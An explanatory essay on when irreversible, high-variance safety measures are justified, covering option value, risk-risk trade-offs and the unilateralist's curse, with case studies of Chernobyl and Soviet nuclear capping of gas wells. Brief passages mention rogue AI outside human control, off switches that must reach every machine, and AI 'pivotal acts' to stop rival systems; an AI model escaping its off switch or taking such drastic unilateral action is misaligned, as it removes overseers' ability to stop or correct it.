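# Drastic and irreversible safety interventions: when they are justified, and what their side effects have been

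## What makes a safety measure irreversible or high-variance, and when it can be justified

A safety intervention is a step taken to prevent a harm or limit one that has begun. Most are easy to reverse. A plant manager can move a badly placed alarm, and a town can raise a speed limit that is too low. Other interventions cannot be undone. Soviet engineers exploded nuclear charges underground to seal burning gas wells, Australian scientists released cane toads to eat the beetles in sugar cane, and Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor in Iraq. Some proposals for stopping a *rogue AI*, meaning an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend, would also be irreversible.

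Whether an irreversible or high-variance safety measure is worth taking depends on how bad the danger is, how likely the measure itself is to cause harm, what people could learn by waiting, and how many other parties could do the same on their own judgement. Economists, engineers, lawyers and philosophers have worked on these questions, and the core of their answers requires only simple arithmetic.

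### Two different properties

An *irreversible intervention* is a step whose main effects nobody can undo at tolerable cost within the time that matters. Without those qualifications, the term could cover everything or almost nothing. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) remarks in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that even an afternoon of tennis is irreversible, because the player will never have that afternoon back. Yet almost anything can be reversed with enough money and a few centuries. A felled forest can grow back in some form, but if that takes 200 years, it will be too late for the people deciding whether to fell it. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how much reversal costs and how long it takes.

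Irreversibility counts against a safety measure only if the permanent change is large and for the worse. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, yet nobody takes special precautions to prevent it.

A *high-variance intervention* is one whose possible results range from much better to much worse than the result of doing nothing. If doing nothing would almost certainly lead to disaster, an intervention with unpredictable results may be able to improve the outcome a great deal and worsen it very little.

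Irreversibility and high variance often occur together, but they are distinct. Demolishing a condemned dam is irreversible, yet engineers can predict the result closely because they know how much water is behind the wall and where it will go. In the first trial of a new drug, nobody knows whether the patients will get better or worse, but the doctors can stop giving the drug at any time. Stopping prevents harm to more patients, though the harm already done may be permanent.

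Releasing a predator to control a pest is both irreversible and high-variance. It is a *self-spreading intervention*, which multiplies or travels without further action by those who released it, as an animal, a gene or a computer worm does. Nobody can recall it, and the size of its effect depends on where it goes.

Uncertainty and irreversibility call for different remedies. Study and small trials reduce uncertainty. The standard remedy for irreversibility is a *fallback*, an older or alternative protection that people keep ready in case the new one fails. If a new protection fails while the old one is still in place, the result is a nuisance, but the same failure can be a catastrophe once people have scrapped the old one.

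### Safe states, and systems that lack one

Engineers often avoid drastic decisions by building systems that people can stop. In *Inherently Safer Design*, Hendershot (2004) sorts the ways of managing a hazard in a chemical plant or consumer product into four groups. Inherent measures remove the hazard, passive ones contain it without moving parts, procedural ones rely on training and rules, and active ones detect an unsafe condition and put the system into a safe state. A *safe state* is a condition in which a hazardous system does no harm and people can leave it alone while they decide what to do. For example, a lawn mower enters a safe state when the operator lets go of the handle and the blade disengages. A storage tank enters one when a switch senses an impending overflow, closes the feed valve and stops the pump, which gives the operators time to find out what went wrong.

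Some systems have no safe state within quick reach. A pilot who shuts down the engines at cruising altitude makes matters worse, because the nearest safe state is a runway that may be an hour away. The operators of a nuclear reactor can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but they must keep cooling the fuel because it still gives off heat. Pressure from a reservoir deep underground feeds a burning gas well, and surface valves can't help once the wellhead is gone. Nobody can control an insect after releasing it. Some machines, such as hospital ventilators, do harm when they stop.

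For AI, the nearest equivalent is an *off switch*, a prepared way to halt an AI system that its operators can later restart. It produces a safe state only if the switch reaches every machine the system runs on.

A permanent and dangerous remedy is hard to defend when a system can be put into a safe state, because people can then take time to decide with little added risk. If there is no safe state, every hour of deliberation adds to the harm or risk, and the urgency behind drastic proposals may be justified.

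### Trading one danger for another

Hendershot also warns that any change to a system, including a new safety feature, can create hazards or enlarge existing ones. A *side effect* is any consequence of an intervention other than the intended one, foreseen or not. His example is chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants, which were introduced in the 1930s to replace poisonous ammonia and sulphur dioxide and flammable light hydrocarbons. They clearly succeeded in reducing those hazards, but people discovered only later that they could harm the environment.

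When a protective measure's side effect is itself a danger, the measure exchanges one danger for another, which is called a *risk-risk trade-off*. The danger that the measure is aimed at is the target risk, and the one that it adds is the countervailing risk. Most later writers use these terms, which come from *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, by the legal scholar Wiener, and from his earlier work with the risk analyst John Graham.

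Car airbags show how much the balance between lives saved and lives lost can vary even within one device. According to late-1990s US government figures that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. That is about 79 lives saved for each death on the driver's side and about five on the passenger's side.

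Graham and Wiener drew such choices as a curve, with protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. At any given level of technology, a regulator can only move along the curve, giving up some of one protection to gain more of the other. Disconnecting airbags, for example, saves some children but leaves some adults to die in crashes they would have survived. A better invention moves the whole curve outward, so that fewer children and adults die. Which kind of change a measure will bring is an empirical question, and people can guess wrong. Wiener expected less forceful airbags to be a move along the curve, but Hendershot reported six years later that the less energetic designs still gave adequate protection in serious collisions.

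Wiener's main comparison is with medicine, where doctors call harm caused by treatment *iatrogenic*. His best evidence was the Harvard Medical Practice Study, whose reviewers examined more than 30,000 records from over 50 hospitals in New York State. They found that 3.7% of hospital stays led to an injury from treatment, and that about 14% of those injuries were fatal. In 72.3% of the cases, no physician had made an error. Most harm of this kind is an occasional result of competent treatment, and hospitals could not stay open under a rule against ever causing it.

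Wiener concludes from this that public policy should make the reduction in the target risk exceed the added risk by as much as possible, rather than aim for zero side effects or ignore them. Whether a side effect is acceptable depends on how serious the target risk is. For example, patients accept very dangerous surgery for a brain tumour but refuse a headache pill that makes them sick.

Drastic measures are hard to judge by their history because they are used more often in desperate situations, where bad outcomes are already more likely. The Harvard reviewers had to allow for how ill the patients were beforehand, because very sick people are more fragile and also get the riskier treatments. Similarly, a bad outcome after a drastic measure is weak evidence against it unless we can estimate what would have happened otherwise.

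Capable people keep missing these common trade-offs, which Wiener blames more on division of labour than on carelessness. One specialist prescribes a drug without knowing what another has learned about the patient's allergies, and one agency reduces its own risk by shifting danger to another agency's area. The chemical engineer Kletz (2004) gives industrial examples in *Looking Beyond ALARP*. After an explosion killed 28 people at the Flixborough chemical plant in England in 1974, the owners rebuilt the plant around a process that was less hazardous on the site but needed phenol. Other factories usually made phenol by a process at least as dangerous as the old one, so Kletz says the owners had exported the hazard.

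Kletz once had an hour to advise his company on whether to send a chemical 200 miles by road as a weak solution or as a corrosive concentrate. The company sent the concentrate, which sounded more dangerous but needed far fewer lorries. Kletz had calculated from average accident rates that this would prevent one death in an ordinary road accident every twelve years, while chemical spills from tankers killed less than one person a year in the whole country.

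Despite these examples, neither Wiener nor Kletz thinks that protective measures usually backfire. Wiener is nearly sure that three decades of American risk regulation did more good than harm, and he suspects that people exaggerate some of the trade-offs on his own list. Kletz describes a check on whether inspecting pipelines by helicopter killed more people than it saved. He says that the question was fair and that the flights proved worthwhile.

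### What waiting is worth

Besides acting or not acting now, people can often decide later. *Option value* is what they gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Two 1974 papers analyzed it mathematically. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the irreversible development of land. In Sunstein's retelling, the authorities must choose between preserving a redwood forest and opening it to loggers, without yet knowing what either is worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option more often than they should, even if they are not averse to risk. Averaging too early ignores the fact that a later decision can depend on what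 planners learn in the meantime.

In an invented example, a hazard costs 100 if it strikes and has a 0.3 chance of ever striking. A permanent fix costs 5 and removes the hazard completely, but it has a 0.2 chance of causing a side effect that costs 80.

Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, while acting now has an expected loss of 5 + 0.2 × 80 = 21. If these are the only two choices, acting now is better.

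Now suppose that the people in charge can wait and run tests that will show for certain whether the side effect would occur. If it would not, they apply the fix, at a loss of 5. If it would, they leave the hazard alone, because the fix would bring a loss of 85, while living with the hazard brings an average loss of at most 30. But the hazard may strike while they wait, with probability *h*. This is part of the original 0.3, so the chance that the hazard strikes later, if nobody removes it, is 0.3 − *h*. Assume also that the hazard strikes at most once, and that its timing is unrelated to whether the fix is harmful.

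| What happens | Probability | Cost | Adds to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard strikes during the wait | *h* | 100 | 100*h* |
| No strike; the fix proves harmless and they apply it | 0.8 × (1 − *h*) | 5 | 4 − 4*h* |
| The fix proves harmful, they leave it, and the hazard strikes later | 0.2 × (0.3 − *h*) | 100 | 6 − 20*h* |
| The fix proves harmful, they leave it, and the hazard never strikes | 0.2 × 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

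The last column adds up to 10 + 76*h*. If waiting is perfectly safe (*h* = 0), the expected loss is 10 from waiting and 21 from acting at once. The difference of 11 is the option value. All of it comes from the cases where the fix would have gone wrong, which have a probability of 0.2 and in which waiting reduces the average loss from 85 to 30.

Danger during the wait reduces that 11. Waiting and acting are equally good when 10 + 76*h* = 21, which gives *h* = 11/76, or about 14.5%. Waiting is better when *h* is below that figure, so nearly half of the whole hazard could fall within the waiting period before acting blind became the better choice. A safe state matters so much because it brings *h* close to zero.

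The case for waiting depends on learning something. If the tests turn out to be useless, the same fix is available after the wait at the same expected cost of 21, and the total is 100*h* + 21 × (1 − *h*), or 21 + 79*h*. That is worse than acting at once for every *h* above zero. If there is an even chance that the tests give a clear answer rather than none, the break-even point falls from 14.5% to about 7%. With one chance in ten of an answer, it falls to about 1.4%. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, states the general rule that delay gains nothing when it cannot reduce ignorance (quasi-option value is the stricter name that environmental economists use). Someone who wants to wait for more information should be able to say what that information is and roughly when it will arrive.

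Arrow and Fisher also assumed, less obviously, that knowledge arrives with time whether or not anybody acts. Hanemann (1985) calls this independent learning in *Quasi-Option Value*. Many safety measures do not fit this assumption. For example, studying a country that does not have an imported insect won't show what the insect will eat there, although laboratory feeding tests may give part of the answer. Where knowledge comes mainly from acting, the sensible form of caution is a small trial, but a self-spreading intervention may spread beyond the trial.

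The evidence on how much option value matters in practice is thin and mixed. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified some additional conservation, but mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forests' value right. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the price people put on losing the chance to learn first was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement, though only 158 people took part. In the invented example, the option value depends heavily on the estimated chance of the side effect. Lowering that chance from 0.2 to 0.05 cuts the option value of a safe wait from 11 to 2.75, and the break-even value of *h* from 14.5% to about 3%.

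The same reasoning can justify acting as well as waiting. On climate change, the OECD chapter identifies two irreversibilities, since neither the money spent on control nor the warming itself can be undone. The damage may grow while governments wait. Richard Posner, an American judge whose argument Sunstein discusses, concluded that modest emissions cuts now are a way of buying an option, because they keep it possible to slow the warming later at a lower cost. Others have argued from the same uncertainty for spending less, because the spending is also irreversible. Option value is a reason to choose whichever course preserves more future choices, but people can disagree about which course that is.

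### When a gamble improves the odds

The comparisons so far have used average losses. Averages mislead when all that matters is whether an outcome meets a threshold, such as whether a patient survives. An ice-hockey team that is one goal behind in the last minute will probably concede another if it replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. Teams do this anyway because it improves their chance of tying, and losing by two is no worse than losing by one.

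Suppose that survival requires a result above 0 and that results follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The mean is the average result, and the standard deviation measures how widely results spread around it. The chance of survival is the share of the area under the curve that lies to the right of 0.

| | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean −1 | 2% | 31% |
| Mean +1 | 98% | 69% |

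If survival requires a result above 0 and the average result is −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 puts the threshold two standard deviations above the average, and only about 2% of results exceed it. Raising the standard deviation to 2 puts the threshold only half a standard deviation above the average, so 31% of results exceed it, even though the average is unchanged. For someone whose average result is already safe, at +1, the same change cuts the chance of survival from 98% to 69%.

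Wiener describes the medical version, which decision analysts call a standard gamble. The choice is between an aggressive therapy that could either cure or kill the patient and a milder one that could bring some improvement or some decline. For a patient who is dying anyway, the aggressive therapy can be the right choice even if its average result is worse. Likewise, in the example, a course with a standard deviation of 2 gives a 16% chance of survival even if its mean is −2. That is about seven times the chance under the steady course, whose mean is −1.

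This result is strong, but people can misuse it because it depends on believing that the mean is below the line. The gamble gains about 29 percentage points if the mean is −1 and loses about 29 if it is +1, so someone unsure which of the two is true should gamble only if −1 is more likely. People in a crisis are not well placed to judge that. A *pivotal act* is a single action, usually imagined as done with a powerful AI, that durably prevents others from building a dangerous one. The argument for such an act depends heavily on this kind of judgement.

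It also treats all failures as equal. In the example with a mean of −1, a result below −3 occurs about three times in 100,000 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 16% of the time with a standard deviation of 2. This doesn't matter to the hockey team, but it matters a great deal if −1 is a ruined factory and −3 is a ruined city, or if the people who would suffer the −3 had no part in the decision and were never in danger from the original hazard.

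### When many parties could act

The calculations so far assume a single decision-maker, but often several governments, laboratories or individuals could each take the same irreversible step alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) examines the case where all of them mean well. Each party estimates the value of the step, with some error, and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. The *unilateralist's curse* is that the party that most overrates the step is the most likely to take it.

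If the step is harmful, and each of *N* parties independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it good, then the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For ten parties with a 5% chance of error each, the chance that at least one acts is about 40%. With fifty parties it is 92%, even though each party is no more likely to err. Auctions show the same pattern, since the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize by the most.

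The formula assumes that the parties' errors are independent, but they are rarely fully independent. Parties that read the same studies tend to make the same mistakes, and if all ten erred together or not at all, the chance would fall back to 5%. So 40% is the top of the range for ten such parties. A less discussed form of the curse occurs when any one party can block a step, as when a treaty needs every signature. The most pessimistic party then decides, and good steps fail to happen. Bostrom and colleagues treat both forms as the same problem, and add that the curse is worse when the step is irreversible, because nobody can correct the outlier's mistake afterwards.

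*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), the journal version of the paper, recommends a principle that would discourage acting alone. Parties can follow it in several ways. They can talk and pool their information. A party that cannot talk to the others can estimate the step's value assuming that its own initial estimate is the most optimistic of all, and so require a higher initial estimate before acting. In one version of the 2013 model, the right threshold rises from 0.54 times the typical error for two parties to 1 times the typical error for four. Parties can also follow the working paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", by agreeing to leave the decision to a group or an institution even if they still think that decision is wrong.

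*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that unilateral action has mostly done good, and notes that the philosophers themselves concede that history does not support their principle. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that societies already limit much of the problem. A chemist with a promising malaria drug need not worry about being the most optimistic chemist in the field, because later testing exists to catch bad drugs. An entrepreneur with a bad idea mostly loses money. Armstrong thinks the curse matters where such safeguards are missing, which he says is the case in rare disasters that no institution has practice handling, in badly regulated fields, and in new technologies, and he put future AI in all three categories.

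The objection and the theory can be reconciled by considering whether a mistake can be corrected. A lone innovator who is wrong usually fails in a way that others can clean up, so a record of many small failures and a few large successes can be good on balance. But if even one actor mistakenly takes an irreversible safety measure, there is no later stage of testing at which others can correct the mistake.

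### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with irreversible harm through the *precautionary principle*. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Popular versions go further and require that a step be shown to be harmless before anyone takes it.

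The stronger version of the precautionary principle can forbid both acting and failing to act. Sunstein notes that, on safety grounds, it may require a country to cut fossil fuel use but also prohibit the nuclear power stations the country may build as a result. The problem is worst with drastic safety measures, because intervening and leaving the hazard alone both risk irreversible damage. Miller and Engemann (2019), in *The precautionary principle and unintended consequences*, similarly object that people often apply the principle without quantitative analysis, and propose a decision tree instead. In their model, the choice still depends a good deal on the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

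Defenders reasonably reply that the Rio wording removes one excuse for delay without requiring inaction, and that its call for cost-effective measures already requires weighing some trade-offs. The principle can also help when one option risks a permanent loss and the other a repairable one, because option value then justifies giving up something extra to avoid the permanent loss. Sunstein calls this extra an irreversibility premium and thinks its size depends on the details. He also allows for losses that no premium captures, such as the extinction of a species, which people do not value on the same scale as money. The invented example above leaves out such losses because it puts everything on a single scale.

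The reply is weaker when both courses could do permanent damage. Sunstein concludes that the choice then depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side, and the principle cannot provide those figures. Wiener warns that regulators often assume the worst about the danger they are fighting, for safety's sake, but use ordinary estimates for the side effects of fighting it. A doctor who did this would overestimate the danger of every illness and operate too often.

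## Chernobyl, 1986: an emergency shutdown and the attempts to smother the reactor

The fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, seconds after an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Over the next two weeks, helicopter crews dropped about 5,000 tonnes of sand, clay, lead, boron and dolomite on the ruin. Miners dug out space for a cooling slab beneath it, and by November builders had put a shelter over it. Two plant workers died that night and 28 more people died of acute radiation syndrome within weeks, according to *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, a summary by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body.

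All four steps were safety measures. The shutdown probably helped to cause the explosion, nearly all the helicopter loads missed the core, and the slab turned out to be unnecessary. But a bad result does not prove a bad decision, since a surgeon who loses a patient may have chosen the best operation available. A fair judgment depends on what the people making the decision knew and what they could have found out in the time they had. The result is still evidence, because it can show that they should have looked harder.

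### How a shutdown button could add power

The main source on the shutdown is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. The report is usually called INSAG-7, after the group, and includes two Soviet investigations as annexes.

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design. Each had a stack of graphite seven metres high, with about 1,660 vertical tubes that held the fuel. Graphite slows neutrons, which helps them split uranium and keep the chain reaction going. Water flowed up the tubes to carry away heat, and also absorbed some neutrons. When the water boiled, the chain reaction sped up, because steam absorbed fewer neutrons than liquid water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, a void being a steam bubble. It is dangerous because more power makes more steam, which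 raises the power further. In normal operation, other effects outweighed this feedback.

Physicists measure changes in reactivity against β, the small share of neutrons that fission releases after a delay. Excess reactivity of more than one β makes the power multiply within a fraction of a second, much faster than any control rod can move. The RBMK's designers had calculated that losing all the cooling water would add two β at first and then shut the reactor down. Calculations in the 1980s gave about five β and no shutdown.

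The operators controlled the reactor with 211 rods. Most had a neutron-absorbing section at the top and graphite hanging below it. The graphite kept water out of the channel when the absorber was withdrawn, so moving the rod had a larger effect on the reaction. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

The shutdown button, AZ-5, sent the rods down together at 0.4 metres per second, so they needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. Absorber replaced water at the top of the core and slowed the reaction there, but at the bottom, graphite pushed out the last 1.25 metres of water over about three seconds. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom sped up. The extra heat boiled more water, and the steam raised the power further.

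Whether this mattered depended on how many rods were already partly inserted, with their absorbers in a position to act at once. Operators expressed this as a margin, counted in equivalent rods. Research after the accident, which a Soviet state commission cites in one of the annexes, gives the effect of the button at three margins:

| Margin (equivalent rods) | Effect in the first seconds after pressing AZ-5 |
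|---|---|
| About 30 | Strong braking |
| About 15 (the minimum allowed) | Less than one β of braking in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Acceleration for the first eight seconds |

On the night of the accident the margin was between six and eight.

### How the core reached that state

The operators were testing a safety feature that would use a turbine still spinning down to drive the pumps for a short time if the station lost its outside power supply. The crew began reducing power on 25 April, but the grid controller in Kyiv asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at about half power until late that evening. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, builds up after power falls. At 00:28 the next morning, the power dropped to about 30 megawatts of heat, although the test was planned for 700. The crew withdrew more control rods to overcome the xenon, but could raise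 the power only to 200 megawatts.

The operators went ahead with the test at that power level. Nearly all the control rods were now withdrawn from the core. Water was entering the core about three degrees below boiling, so a small rise in power could fill the lower part of the tubes with steam. The chain reactions in the upper and lower halves of the core were almost independent, so slowing the reaction at the top did little to slow it at the bottom.

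The test began at 01:23:04. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, AZ-5, at 01:23:40, and three seconds later alarms signalled that power was rising rapidly. Fuel broke up and burst the tubes that held it. The space around the core could safely vent the steam from only two burst tubes. More than two burst, and the steam lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover, which tore the remaining tubes and jammed the control rods about halfway down.

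### What INSAG-7 corrected, and what remains in dispute

The advisory group's first report, INSAG-1, came out in 1986 and relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna. They had blamed the operators and not mentioned the rod defect. INSAG-7 withdrew several of the charges. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The chief engineer had authorized the crew to disconnect the emergency cooling system, and disconnecting it did not affect the accident. The crew had also blocked an automatic shutdown that would have operated when the turbine stopped. INSAG-1 had said that this shutdown "would have saved the reactor", but it would have inserted the same rods and might well have destroyed the reactor about half a minute earlier.

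INSAG-7 still faulted the crew. They broke the rule on the minimum margin, and when they could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think. The commission added that any use of the emergency shutdown from about 00:30 would apparently have damaged the core, even if the crew had abandoned the test, though it said this needed further study.

The shutdown button's exact role in the explosion is still uncertain. The timing suggests that it contributed, because the recorders show no rise in power during the 36 seconds of the test before somebody pressed it. The commission found no reason why anyone needed to press it at that moment, and concluded that pressing it started the accident.

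Three Soviet computer models of the shutdown gave peaks of about 3.5, 9 and 80 times the starting power, and none of them reproduced the alarms after three seconds. The institute that had designed the reactor, and so had an interest in the answer, concluded that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel and that something else, perhaps failing pumps, must have contributed. The commission replied that the models were too sensitive to settle the point, because within a 20% uncertainty in the initial power distribution, the number of fuel assemblies that reached the point of destruction could be either 5 or 40.

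Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes the rival view that slowing pumps and slightly warmer water started the boiling at the bottom of the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the test, rejected the theory of failing pumps in a reply to INSAG-7 and blamed the reactor's design. The advisory group called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and doubted that anyone would ever know for certain. It thought the answer hardly mattered, because the defect was real and could have destroyed the reactor.

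### Who knew about the rods

Engineers found the defect by experiment in late 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth at Chernobyl. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but neither the changes nor the proposed limits on withdrawing rods took effect. According to the IAEA group, people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

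The man who pressed AZ-5 had no reason to expect it to speed up the reaction, because the button was supposed to put the reactor in the safest possible state. The rule on the minimum margin gave him no warning either. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the rule dated from a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant, and the Chernobyl staff understood it as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

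Pressing the button was reasonable given the information the operator had, but continuing the test was not, because the crew knew that the reactor was far from the condition they had planned for. The designers have the weakest defence, because they had measured the effect, drawn up remedies and had more than two years to act. Less than six weeks after the explosion, the authorities announced that rods would stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core and that the minimum margin would double to 30. Engineers later installed a separate set of emergency rods that took 2.5 seconds to go in.

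### The helicopter drops

The officials who arrived on 26 April had no emergency plan for an accident of this size, and the first reports misled them. The nuclear engineer Alexander Sich, who spent 18 months in the exclusion zone studying the destroyed reactor, writes in the Kyiv Post that a senior energy official believed for most of the first day that water was still cooling the core. Some staff had seen the wreckage that morning but were either afraid to report it or not believed.

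Within 36 hours the officials had decided to drop material on the reactor from helicopters. Booth, writing for the aviation site FlightGlobal, says they ruled out water because they could not pump enough into the core, and too little would have made matters worse. The drops ran from 27 April to about 10 May, with most of the material falling by 2 May.

| Material | Approximate amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
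| Boron carbide | 40 tonnes | Absorb neutrons, so that the chain reaction could not restart |
| Dolomite | 800 tonnes | Break down in the heat and give off carbon dioxide, to starve the burning graphite of oxygen |
| Lead | 2,400 tonnes | Melt and carry heat away; in Booth's account, block radiation |
| Sand and clay | 1,800 tonnes | Cover the core and filter the escaping particles |

Sich found that almost none of the dropped material had reached the core, although Soviet officials credited the drops with putting out the fire. The explosion had left the reactor's lid tilted above the shaft, where it blocked the view from the air. The pilots aimed at a red glow, which came from pieces of core lying about 12 metres to the east. Researchers who later entered the building took about 200 drill samples and found only traces of the dropped material in the solidified fuel. This is strong evidence,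 because lead or boron that had melted into the fuel would still be there.

Sich's account also bears on an older argument about whether the drops made the accident worse. Soviet figures showed the release of radioactive material falling for several days, climbing again until about 5 May, and then falling abruptly. One explanation was that the dropped material had covered the fuel and trapped its heat, so that the fuel grew hotter and released more of the substances that evaporate easily. If Sich is right, there was no such cover, and the fuel heated up by itself. The loads that fell nearby might have changed how air moved through the ruin, but that is a much weaker effect. So the drops probably did little to put out the fire or feed it, and we can learn very little from Chernobyl about what covering an exposed core would do.

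According to Sich, the core lay open to the air for about nine days, melted through the structures below and flowed into the basement, where it cooled and hardened on its own. *Half an hour after the beginning of the accident* (Bogatov, Borovoi and colleagues, 2005) also describes a second phase after the explosion, in which the fuel reacted with the building's materials for many days.

The first drops are easy to defend because nobody could see into the shaft, the glow looked like a burning core, and a restarted chain reaction was a reasonable fear. Continuing them is harder to defend because, according to Sich, releases rose on 30 April and 1 May, when the cover should have been reducing them. Faced with those figures in Vienna that August, Valery Legasov, the chemist who led the Soviet delegation, reportedly answered, "We have to be seen [to be] doing something." If that is accurate, the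 drops had become partly for show, and the crews who flew more than 1,800 sorties over the reactor were exposed to radiation partly for that reason.

By August the officials had no excuse for claiming that the fire had been smothered, since aerial photographs showed that the core was uncovered. That claim also made a low estimate of the release easier to believe. The Soviet estimate was about 50 million curies, a unit of radioactivity. Sich's estimate is 80 to 100 million, and a Swedish estimate that includes additional volatile substances approaches 200 million.

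### The cooling slab

The concrete slab planned under the reactor, with cooling pipes inside it, was a precaution against melted fuel burning through the foundations and reaching the groundwater, which drains towards the Pripyat and Dnieper rivers. About 400 miners worked around the clock, mostly in May and June, to tunnel towards the site from a pit outside. They rode to the pit in an armoured personnel carrier and pushed the spoil out by hand in trolleys. Concrete workers followed them.

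How much the heat and radiation harmed the miners is uncertain. Popular accounts give alarming figures for how many died young, but those figures are hard to trace to any medical study, and coal mining itself shortens lives.

The slab was never needed, because the fuel hardened in the basement above it. Building it was not necessarily a mistake, since in early May nobody could rule out a melt-through, and contaminated rivers would have affected millions of people. The slab also had a narrower range of possible results than the helicopter drops. It could fail or prove useless, but it was unlikely to make the reactor hotter, and any harm would fall mostly on the people building it.

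The sharp fall in releases around 6 May was a reason to reconsider the project while much of the digging still lay ahead, but not a conclusive one, because nobody knew where the fuel was. Officials later lowered a detector from a helicopter and concluded from its readings that most of the fuel was still in the reactor shaft. Years afterwards, researchers found the detector in a spent-fuel pool about 12 metres from the shaft, and the shaft itself was almost empty. With measurements that unreliable, finishing the slab was probably sensible, though the miners would have had good reason to ask for a better estimate of the danger.

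### The shelter and the arch

Builders finished the first shelter, usually called the sarcophagus, in November 1986. Sich, who examined the drawings on site, calls it a steel tent over ruins, whereas Soviet officials described it as a massive casing of concrete and steel that sealed in the debris. He puts the volume of concrete at about 161,000 cubic metres, compared with the 300,000 to 410,000 that Soviet sources claimed, and says much of it leaked away through holes in the building. The shelter was never airtight and might not have survived a strong wind or an earthquake.

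The shelter was still a reasonable stopgap. Radioactive dust lay in the open, and careful construction would have meant years of work beside an uncovered reactor. But the builders could not make the shelter last, which left the problem of how to later take down an unstable structure full of fuel.

Engineers assembled the New Safe Confinement, a steel arch, near the old shelter and slid it over the shelter on rails. AP's *Ukrainians thought they had reduced the risks at Chernobyl. Then Russia invaded* (2026) gives its cost as $2.1 billion and its completion date as 2019. Its designers meant it to withstand a severe tornado, though not war, and to last a century, which would give people time to dismantle the old shelter underneath.

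On 14 February 2025 a drone carrying explosives struck the arch. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied targeting the plant and accused Ukraine of staging the attack. The blast injured nobody, and monitors outside detected no rise in radiation. But according to The Irish Times' *The €500m hole in Chernobyl's roof* (2026), it tore the outer shell and started a fire that smouldered for 17 days. Officials told the newspaper that corrosion would set in within four years without major repairs.

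The IAEA inspected the arch later in 2025 and found that it "can no longer fulfil its essential safety role", according to TRT World's *Drone strike damages Chernobyl nuclear plant’s protective shield, disrupts key safety functions*. The plant's management gives a milder account in Radio Svoboda's *ЧАЕС про захисне укриття* (2026). It accepts that the arch is no longer airtight, but says the arch still partly isolates the reactor, its load-bearing structure is undamaged and no radioactive material has escaped. It rates the risk of an uncontrolled release as minimal, provided nothing else hits the site.

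That condition looks doubtful. *IAEA warning after drone hits used fuel facility near Chernobyl* (World Nuclear News, June 2026) reported significant structural damage to a building at a spent-fuel store in the same exclusion zone. Repairing the arch will cost about €500 million, and when the IAEA inspected it, only limited temporary work had been done on the roof. Workers cannot begin dismantling the 1986 shelter until the arch is sound again, and Greenpeace warns that the shelter is increasingly likely to collapse first.

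## Runaway wells: Soviet nuclear charges and the capping of Macondo in 2010

On 1 December 1963, drillers in the Urta-Bulak gas field in southern Uzbekistan lost control of a well at a depth of 2,450 metres. More than 12 million cubic metres of gas a day escaped and burned, enough to supply a city the size of St Petersburg. The fire burned for almost three years, until Soviet engineers fired a 30-kiloton nuclear charge deep underground beside the well on 30 September 1966. The flame went out 23 seconds later.

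Soviet engineers tried the same method on four more wells, the last in 1981. When an oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US government rejected using a nuclear charge. The well's owner, BP, closed it with a set of valves that its crews could reopen, and even that frightened the officials who had to approve it.

### How a nuclear charge closes a well

The charge pushes rock across the bore far below the surface, which cuts off the fuel rather than blowing out the flame. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (2000), by Milo Nordyke of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, is the fullest account in English and describes the procedure at Urta-Bulak.

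Engineers picked the middle of a 200-metre-thick bed of clay above the gas reservoir, about 1,500 metres down, which was deep enough to hold back the gas once the bore was shut. Crews drilled a slanted hole from a distance, aimed to pass close to the runaway well at that depth. They cooled the bottom of the hole to a temperature that the charge could withstand, lowered the charge and plugged the hole above it. The explosion drives the surrounding rock outward, and the designers expected it to squeeze shut any bore within 25 to 50 metres, depending on the yield.

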